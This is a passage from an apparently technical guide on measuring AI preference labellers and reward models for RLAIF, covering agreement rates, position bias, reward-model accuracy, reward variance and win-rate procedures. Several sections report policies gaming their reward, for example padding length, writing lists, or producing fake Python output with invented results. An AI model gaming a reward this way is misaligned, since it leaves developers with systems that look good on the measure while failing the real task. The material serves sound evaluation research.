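$$A=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j}P^{\text{AI}}_{i,j}=p^{\text{H}}_{i}\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the number of pairs, $P^{\text{AI}}_{i,j}$ is the labeller's soft label for response $j$ in pair $i$, and $p^{\text{H}}_i$ is the response the person preferred. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. To compute the rate, a team should:

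1. Draw a random sample of the pairs the labeller will have to judge, and have people label them.
2. Run the labeller on every pair in both orders.
3. Average the two results into one soft label.
4. Take the response with the higher value as the labeller's choice.
5. Count how often that choice matches the person's.

The kitten pair, with its soft label of 0.7 to 0.3, is a match if the person also preferred the long summary. A soft label of 0.51 to 0.49 would count just as much, so the agreement rate doesn't reflect the AI labeller's confidence.

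How ties are handled can change the agreement rate more than the choice of labeller does. In *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chat, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same verdict on 66% of comparisons when they could answer "tie". Excluding every comparison that either model had called a tie raised agreement to 82%. For agreement between people, the paper cites 63% with ties and 81% without.

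### Sampling error and chance

The standard error of an agreement rate $A$ measured on $D$ pairs is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/D}$. For 78% agreement on 3,500 pairs, roughly the size of Lee and colleagues' samples, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.4 points.

When two labelling prompts are compared on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they lead to different choices affect the gap in agreement. A gap of 1.9 points on 3,500 pairs is a net difference of about 66 matches with people's choices. If the prompts led to different choices on 350 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a net difference above 37, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If they differed on 1,400 pairs, chance could produce a net difference of 73, so it could explain the gap. A study should therefore report how many choices changed between prompts.

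Guessing also produces agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e},$$

where $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On balanced pairs, where the preferred response comes first half the time, $A_e$ is 0.5 and an agreement rate of 78% gives a kappa of 0.56. The correction is larger when one answer dominates. If people call 90% of responses harmless, a labeller that always answers "harmless" agrees with them 90% of the time and has a kappa of zero.

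### The ceiling set by human disagreement

When people disagree with each other, no labeller can agree with all of them. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and each person picks it with probability $q$, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 75% of the time,

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.75,\qquad q\approx 0.85.$$

A labeller that picks the better response with probability $a$ then agrees with a person at the rate

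$$A=aq+(1-a)(1-q).$$

Setting $A$ to 0.78 gives an $a$ of about 0.90. On these assumptions, the labeller is wrong on about 10% of pairs, not 22%, and is more accurate than a typical person. Even a perfect labeller would have a measured agreement of only 85%.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The first is that people are equally reliable on every pair. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on half the pairs and splits evenly on the rest. Two people still agree 75% of the time, but no labeller can match people's labels more than 75% of the time except by luck. In general, human agreement of 75% means the ceiling is between 75% and 85%. Having several people label each pair makes it possible to estimate where in that range it falls.

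The second assumption, that errors are independent, can make a labeller look much more accurate than it is. Suppose the worse response is longer on 10% of pairs, and its length misleads every person and the labeller. People can still agree with each other 75% of the time and with the labeller 78% of the time. Applying the same equations to the other 90% of pairs shows that the labeller is now right on only about 80% of all pairs. Both agreement figures are the same as when it was right on 90%, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

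Length is a realistic example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that length systematically affects both human and AI preferences, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for longer responses in the data.

People can also make mistakes that the labeller doesn't, and then the labeller's correct answers lower its agreement rate. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with experts and crowd workers. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On consistency, one of four criteria for judging a summary, Gemma 3 scored 0.65 against the experts, while the crowd's median rating scored −0.35. A team with only crowd labels would have concluded that Gemma 3 was a poor judge. On fluency, though, the judges and the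 crowd all agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

*RLTHF* (2025) gives another reason to doubt human labels as a standard. Its researchers flipped the human labels that a model contradicted (20% of the labels in the Reddit summary data and 25% in Anthropic's dialogue data). Policies trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than policies trained on the original ones.

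### Which pairs go into the sample

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people disagree more often when two responses are closer in quality. If the responses' hidden quality scores differ by 2, a person picks the better one 88% of the time, and two people agree on 79% of such pairs. If the scores differ by 0.5, two people agree on only 53%. A team can therefore raise its agreement rate considerably by picking easier pairs.

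*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often hired labellers agreed with the researchers on the Reddit summaries that Lee and colleagues later used. Agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers compared two samples from one trained policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a model's summary with one written by a person.

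Lee and colleagues' best-known agreement figure, 78% for summarisation, is not directly comparable with the human figures they judged it against. They considered 78% good in absolute terms because Stiennon and colleagues had found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. But Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeller had been highly confident, with a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues left out ties but did not otherwise filter by confidence, and they used only pairs in which both summaries came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model.

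The AI labeller therefore had the easier test. A fairer human figure is probably at least 80%. Stiennon and colleagues calculated how confident each human labeller had to be in a label for such labels to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average. Those thresholds may differ from Lee and colleagues' cut-off, so 80% is only a rough guide. But if human agreement is 80%, the ceiling calculation gives an accuracy of 86% for the AI labeller and 89% for a person, which reverses the earlier order.

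Lee and colleagues applied no confidence filter for helpful and harmless dialogue, where their best prompts reached 69.1% and 72.1% agreement with people, respectively. The higher agreement on summaries doesn't show that the labeller is better at judging summaries than dialogue, because both the task and the selection of pairs differed.

Recent benchmarks show the same dependence. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three of them. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. MT-Bench's labels are human preferences about open-ended conversations, while JudgeBench's labels are based on whether answers are objectively correct. Noisy human labels would explain why the judges' scores differ so little on MT-Bench.

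For RLAIF, the most useful sample comes from the pairs the labeller will have to judge. Each pair usually consists of two responses from the same policy, which are among the hardest to tell apart.

### How much the labelling prompt matters

Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts for summaries and ten for dialogue. These are some of the agreement rates:

| Labelling prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
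|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight worked examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

No prompt was best on all three tasks. Including worked examples in the prompt raised agreement with people on harmlessness but lowered it on the other two tasks. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, the researchers repeated the one-example test on summaries ten times, with a different random example each time. The best of the ten only equalled the 76.1% agreement they got with no example.

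Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the resulting preferences lowered the labeller's agreement with people. With 16 samples, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at the lowest sampling temperature (a setting for how random the text is) and to 72.8% at the highest. Lee and colleagues suspect that the sampled reasoning was of lower quality.

Most of these differences are one or two points, and the highest of the eleven scores will be partly due to luck. A team should choose the prompt on one set of pairs and report agreement on another. Even then, the prompt with the highest agreement might not give the best reward model, as Lee and colleagues' follow-up showed.

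### Position bias

A labeller has position bias if its choice depends on which response comes first. Lee and colleagues measured it as the share of pairs on which the labeller chose the same position after they swapped the responses. For summaries, this was 18% for the largest PaLM 2 model, 21% for the middle one and 56% for the smallest. Choosing at random each time would give 50%, so the smallest model was less consistent than chance. When the models chose the same position both times, the largest chose the first position 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.

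Averaging the two orders cancels position bias but doesn't make the labeller better at telling the responses apart. If the labeller gives the long kitten summary 0.8 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average of 0.55 counts as a choice of the long summary, even though the two verdicts contradict each other. If the largest model matched people only half the time on the 18% of pairs where its verdicts were inconsistent, it must have matched them on 84% of the other pairs to reach 78% overall.

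Newer models are still affected by the order in which they see the two options. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 swapped pairs each. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed their verdicts on anywhere from 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 is much larger than GPT-OSS-120b, so Lee and colleagues' finding that larger models in one family are less affected by order doesn't carry over to comparisons between families.

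A team can't assume which position the labeller will favour, either. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second response, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position.

Studies also measure position bias in different ways. *Reliability without Validity* measures how far the first response's win rate is from 50%, and finds gaps from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure shows no bias if a judge wrongly favours the first position as often as the second, even though many of its verdicts reverse when the responses are swapped. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds position bias mostly on close pairs, so a study can lower its figure by including easy ones. The reversal rate on the pairs that need labelling is more useful.

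### Recent comparisons with people and experts

Agreement with experts is often high but uneven. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which judges agreed with medical experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Small changes to the material can greatly reduce agreement. In one study it covers, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts and 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

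Many comparisons give the AI labeller an easier target than they give people. Researchers often score the labeller against the median or majority of several human labels, then compare that score with the rate at which individuals agree with each other. In the first ceiling calculation, people are right 85% of the time and the labeller 90%, so two people agree 75% of the time and the labeller agrees with one person 78% of the time. A majority of three people is right 94% of the time, and the labeller agrees with that majority 85% of the time. The fair comparison for that 85% is the 81% that a fourth person would score against the same majority.

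*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to three sets of human ratings from software engineering. It compares each rater with the median of the others. With the correction, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline overall.

On the items that people disputed most, some AI judges still seemed to outperform people. To test this, He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place. On one of these tasks, rating how well a summary covers a piece of code, the person showed the same apparent advantage. Choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees low agreement among those raters, so anyone else looks good by comparison.

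They also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same ratings and found no consistent improvement over the original judges, which included GPT-4. The result comes from only one field, but it is a reason not to assume that a generally stronger model will agree with people more.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

An agreement rate has no built-in pass mark, so *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes one. For each human annotator, a paired t-test checks whether the model agrees with the other annotators about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes overall if it succeeds in at least half of these comparisons. The test needs the same people to label every item, which is rare in large preference datasets.

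Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one of the three with the model's. With $R_h$ as the agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) among the three people and $R_m$ as the agreement after the replacement, the model passes if

$$R_m+0.1\,(1-R_h)>R_h$$

in at least 95% of the resamples. Replacing a person may therefore increase disagreement by no more than a tenth.

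Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 35%. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the pass rate to 47%, though some of that rise must come from having more attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. About 100 items were often enough to reach a verdict.

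The dataset closest to RLAIF is MultiPref, which contains preferences between model responses. Human agreement was only 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. The test's margin allows agreement to fall to about 0.21, so the test is lenient when people disagree a lot. In simulations, a random labeller began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is above 0.2.

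The test tracks accuracy where a correct answer exists. On a set of labelled photographs, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But the test can't reveal errors that the model and the annotators share.

It also replaces only one person in three, whereas RLAIF replaces everybody, so one labeller's quirks run through all the labels.

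### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two labellers both pick the better response on 78% of pairs. The first errs at random and is equally likely to be wrong on every pair. The better response still wins 78% of the time, so a reward model trained on enough of these labels learns to score it higher. The second labeller always picks the longer response, which happens to be better in 78% of the pairs. More of its labels only strengthen the reward for length. The policy then learns to write longer responses until they are all too long. At that point the longer of two responses may usually be the worse one, in which case the second labeller's agreement rate has fallen even though the labeller hasn't changed.

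*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of training labels with random ones to test how much random error a reward model can tolerate. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell to 53%, near chance, only when all the labels were random.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models on decimal sums, whose answers a program can check, and added mistakes to the reward. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Withholding reward from correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

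Rewarding wrong answers that had a recognisable feature was far more damaging. In the results Gupta and Joshi report, accuracy ended at 85.6% with a correct reward. When any response containing "Certainly" earned the reward, accuracy levelled off early and ended at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something like Python code with an invented output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%.

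The reward's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the reward was almost always right at the start, because the policy learned to produce the rare responses that the reward scored incorrectly. In one comparison, accuracy collapsed with one reward but only levelled off with another that made strictly more errors.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also used arithmetic and held the amount of error constant. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, and errors did more harm when they matched the policy's own mistakes. The second finding is a concern for laboratories that use the same model as labeller and policy. All of these experiments used a right-or-wrong reward for each response, which is closer to direct RLAIF than to training on preference pairs.

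A team can look for systematic errors in the pairs on which the labeller and people disagree. The disagreements are systematic if length, formatting or the identity of the model that wrote each response predicts their direction. This check misses biases that people share with the labeller, but pairs edited to differ in one feature can expose some of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes exaggerating one feature of a response, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, while keeping the rest of its content. Reward models and AI evaluators chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%.

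Using several AI labellers helps less than it would if they were independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone.

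## Testing the reward model

In the standard pipeline, the policy learns from the reward model, not directly from the labeller. A good labeller can still lead to a poor policy if the reward model predicts its labels poorly, or predicts them well only on responses the policy no longer produces.

### Three figures that are easy to confuse

A team that trains on AI labels usually has three figures to hand:

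- Accuracy on human labels is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response a person preferred.
- Accuracy on AI labels is the same share, with the labeller's choice as the right answer.
- Training reward is the average score that the policy's responses reach during reinforcement learning.

Only accuracy on human labels compares the reward model with people. Accuracy on AI labels measures how well the reward model copied the labeller. Suppose the labeller matches people on 78% of pairs and the reward model matches the labeller on 88% of new ones. The reward model's accuracy on human labels could then be anywhere from 66%, if it is wrong every time it disagrees with the labeller, to 90%, if every disagreement corrects one of the labeller's mistakes. If the labeller always picks the longer response, a reward model could score 100% on AI labels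 by learning only to compare lengths.

Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the average training reward rises if the training code works, whatever the reward model measures. It would rise even if the team had fitted the reward model to random labels. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with PPO on a pool of more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily throughout, but results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved. A flat training reward is more informative, because it points to a bug, too strong a KL penalty or a reward model that gives the policy's responses nearly the same score.

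### Accuracy compared with the trained policies

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and one on AI labels for each of their three tasks. They tested all six on held-out human preferences, and people then judged the policies trained with these reward models.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Human verdict on the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | RLAIF preferred to RLHF 50% of the time |
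| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | RLAIF preferred to RLHF 52% of the time |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, 76% of RLHF responses |

The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on every task, but it did not produce a clearly better policy on any of them. Part of its lead probably comes from the test, because the held-out labels come from the same source as its training labels, so learning the annotators' habits, including bad ones, raises its score. The gap on harmlessness is also small given the size of the test set. Anthropic's held-out set has about 2,000 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of at least one percentage point.

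The earlier comparison of two labelling prompts, in which people preferred the policy from the less accurate reward model 59% to 41%, is harder to explain away, because both reward models learned from AI labels. Lee and colleagues also trained a third reward model on labels from the smallest PaLM 2, and its accuracy was only 66.4%. These are the three policies' win rates against the fine-tuned model they started from:

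| Labels | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest PaLM 2, short prompt | 77.9% | 63% |
| Largest PaLM 2, detailed prompt with reasoning | 74.2% | 67% and 71%, in two comparisons |
| Smallest PaLM 2, detailed prompt with reasoning | 66.4% | 68% |

The most accurate reward model produced the policy with the lowest win rate. A plot of accuracy against compute per label would have fallen by 3.7 points from the short prompt to the detailed one, even though the policy improved. Using the smallest labeller instead of the largest lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, but the drop in win rate from 71% to 68% wasn't statistically significant, and both rates are 59% after correcting for length.

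The three policies show that a change in reward-model accuracy can come with a change in policy quality of a different size or in the opposite direction. With only three policies and no repeated training runs reported, the results can't establish that accuracy is useless. A study that varies the number of labels but measures only reward-model accuracy tests how reward models scale and leaves the claim about RLAIF untested.

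### What is lost in copying the labeller

To find out what the reward model loses, a team should run it and the labeller on the same human-labelled pairs and count four cases. These invented counts for 1,000 pairs fit the 78% and 88% above:

| | Reward model matches the person | Reward model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller matches the person | 700 | 80 |
| Labeller doesn't | 40 | 180 |

The reward model is 74% accurate, four points below the labeller. It repeated 180 of the labeller's errors, corrected 40 and added 80 of its own. More AI labels can reduce the 80 new errors, because they give the reward model more examples to learn from. They are unlikely to reduce the 180 repeated errors if those are systematic, and they could undo some of the 40 corrections by making the reward model copy the labeller more closely. The table therefore gives an early indication of whether buying more labels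 is likely to help.

Fitting a reward model can remove much of the random error from the labels. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, yet the reward model trained on its labels reached 66.4%. For the largest model, agreement rose from 76.1% to 77.9% with the short prompt but fell from 78.0% to 74.2% with the detailed prompt. These changes are only approximate because the figures come from different sets of pairs. The fall may be because labels based on written reasoning are harder for a small reward model to reproduce, since it has to give a score without reasoning first. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

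### Staleness and direct scoring

The reward model also goes stale as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. A team can measure this without human labels by drawing new pairs from the policy at the start, middle and end of training and running the labeller on them. If the reward model matches the labeller on 88% of the first pairs and 75% of the last, the initial 12% disagreement is copying error. The further 13-point drop may come from staleness, or the later pairs may be closer in quality and so harder to rank. The team can check by fitting a new reward model to some of the late pairs and testing it on others. If agreement returns to about 88%, the old reward model was stale.

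Lee and colleagues measured both losses together by comparing direct scoring with a reward model. The smallest PaLM 2 was the labeller in both runs. In one run, they trained a reward model on its pairwise choices, and in the other they used its scores from 1 to 10 as the reward. People preferred the policy trained with direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoids both the copying step and staleness.

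Another possible reason is that the smallest PaLM 2 had severe position bias, so many of its pairwise labels were averages of two contradictory verdicts and must have contained little information. Position bias can't affect the score of a single response. The 60% may therefore overstate how much worse using a reward model is when the labeller is good at comparing pairs. Lee and colleagues didn't try direct scoring with the largest PaLM 2, which would have helped to settle this. Refitting the reward model halfway through training would help show how much staleness contributed.

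### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Training a policy for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose one by its score on a public benchmark. Most benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses whose ranking is known. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between that accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with the reward model.

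Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) still provide the best evidence from human judges, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, built a preference dataset from each model's scores and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models.

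Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than the other measures they tried, with a correlation of 0.77 on their benchmark. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that this is because the policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the data can't distinguish 0.77 from 0.80. Scores on the older RewardBench were negatively correlated with the votes.

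The size of the reward model was also a poor predictor of the policy's rating. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies. A reward model with 7 billion parameters produced a policy rated 1204, while one with 20 billion from the same family produced a policy rated 1173, slightly below the untrained Llama's 1178.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on a benchmark with their performance in best-of-N sampling. On the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four for each of 1,865 prompts, which are mostly unpublished questions from real users. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses from the same fine-tuned model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

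The link was much weaker with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from a starting point that averaged 54.1 across nine tests. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about the same result, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached on the same preference data. In a scaling study, the reward model's benchmark score could therefore rise by nearly 20 points without changing the policy's performance.

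Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than that. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different fine-tuned models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model. In a scaling study, every reward model along the scaling axis should therefore start from the same checkpoint.

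In the past year, researchers have found the same problem with larger reward models and AI judges. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy raised its reward by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

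*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two AI judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The judges scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Training reward rose steadily with both, but average test results kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

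Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly chooses the kinder response, but does so because that response has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the reasoning failed this check in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

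Across the reward models they trained with, the correlation between plain accuracy and the policy's results was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When a choice counted as correct only if the reason for it was also right, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. Much of that difference comes from the one run that collapsed. Without it, the published scores for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking reasons still looks useful, especially for spotting a reward model that will cause a collapse, but six or seven policies are too few to estimate how much better the stricter measure predicts results.

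### Why a more accurate reward model can train more slowly

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt:

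$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Suppose the policy writes only two summaries of the kitten post, each half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, for a variance of 1. Another scores them 0.1 and −0.1, for a variance of 0.01. Both rank the summaries correctly, but with the same learning rate and no KL penalty, the first update with the second reward model is a tenth as large. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. In this example, the bound is 4.6 times as high for the second reward model.

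Multiplying every score by ten would fix the low variance in the example, so the researchers put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Low variance then means that a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even though it separates other responses well. A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another, and in their experiments with public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy.

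They also trained five reward models, varying the share of response pairs that came from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from other models. A separate reward model supplied all the labels, which they treated as correct.

| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
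|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, had the lowest accuracy on the responses it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, so a team that tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the wrong model.

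After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation is partly an artefact of including an artificial reward model that ranked everything perfectly but had a variance of only 0.111. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so we can't tell from them which of the two helped. High variance also isn't enough on its own. Training against a small public reward model that had the highest variance for every policy raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

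### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every error equally, although some errors affect training more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that reinforcement learning generally makes a response more likely if its score is above the policy's current average and less likely if it is below. Suppose the average is 0, and the reward model gives the better of two summaries −0.8 and the worse −0.5. The order is wrong, but training makes both summaries less likely, so the error does little damage. If the better summary instead scores 1.0 and the worse 1.5, training favours the worse one.

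Some reward errors can even help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy first learns to write it almost every time and then stalls. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy learned the best one without stalling. Rubrics can cause the same problem. When Shang and colleagues gave half marks for meeting one of two requirements, a small Qwen model sometimes learned to meet only the easier one.

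They used this to build a looser measure, which counts a pair as correct if the preferred response scores higher or the rejected one scores below the policy's average. They then trained four small policies with 13 reward models each, again treating another reward model's scores as the truth. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy. But no version of accuracy had a correlation with improvement above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

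Lee and colleagues' less accurate reward model trained the better policy. Its errors may not have hurt training, or may even have helped, or its rewards may have had greater variance. Their paper reports neither the errors nor the variance, so the cause remains unknown.

### What to report

Accuracy on human labels is worth reporting if the pairs come from the policy. A team can have people label 500 pairs from the starting policy and 500 from the trained one, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about two percentage points. Running the AI labeller on the same pairs shows how many of the reward model's errors came from the labeller and how many the reward model added.

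A best-of-N curve shows what happens when selection gets stronger. Frick and colleagues drew 32 responses to each prompt, had the reward model choose the best of $K$ of them, and plotted the true quality of its choice for every $K$ from 1 to 32:

$$Q(K)=\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{y\in S_K} r_\phi(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $S_K$ is a random set of $K$ responses and $g$ is their true quality, such as whether a program passes its tests. For open-ended tasks, people or an independent evaluator have to supply $g$. A second curve for a perfect judge shows how much better the choices could have been. If $Q$ falls as $K$ grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to bad responses, as many reward models did on one of Frick and colleagues' coding tests. A rising curve is encouraging but doesn't predict how much RL will improve the policy. Hou and colleagues found that policies trained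 with PPO gained considerably less than best-of-N did with the same reward model.

Checking calibration can reveal a problem that accuracy misses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 between two scores means people should prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. The team can group pairs by their gap and compare these predictions with what people chose. The team should also include questions with several equally good answers, as Malik and colleagues did with "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the scores of right answers should differ less from each other than from those of wrong answers. If "red" scores well above the other right answers, the policy may learn to give it every time.

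For every point on the scaling axis, the team should report the spread of the reward model's scores across several responses to each prompt, sampled from the starting policy. A reward model fitted to 80,000 labels may produce wider gaps between scores than one fitted to 5,000. Doubling all the gaps leaves accuracy unchanged, but it lets the policy move further from its starting point for the same $\beta$, much as halving the KL penalty would. Policies could then improve with the number of labels only because the penalty was effectively weaker. To rule this out, the team can put all the reward models on a common scale before training the policies and compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

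## Measuring the quality of the trained model

A reward model that passes every test can still produce a disappointing policy, so a scaling study has to compare the finished policies themselves. The usual measure is the win rate, and a sound procedure for measuring it looks like this:

1. Before training, write down which checkpoint of each run will count, such as the last one.
2. Set aside prompts that play no part in training, tuning or choosing checkpoints.
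3. Pick one opponent, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from, and keep it for every policy on the scaling axis.
4. Generate responses from all the models to the same prompts, with the same sampling settings.
5. Hide which model wrote each response. Show AI evaluators both orders, and randomise the order for people.
6. Have several people judge the same prompts, to measure how much they disagree.
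7. Count a tie as half a win, and report the win rate with a confidence interval.

Comparing every policy with the same fixed opponent keeps the number of comparisons manageable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) points out that the number of possible pairs grows quadratically with the number of models. Eight policies form 28 pairs, but need only eight comparisons with a fixed opponent. The opponent shouldn't be too weak, though. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 60% would raise a 95% win rate to only 96.6%, so a curve of win rates can flatten just because the policies already beat the opponent almost every time.

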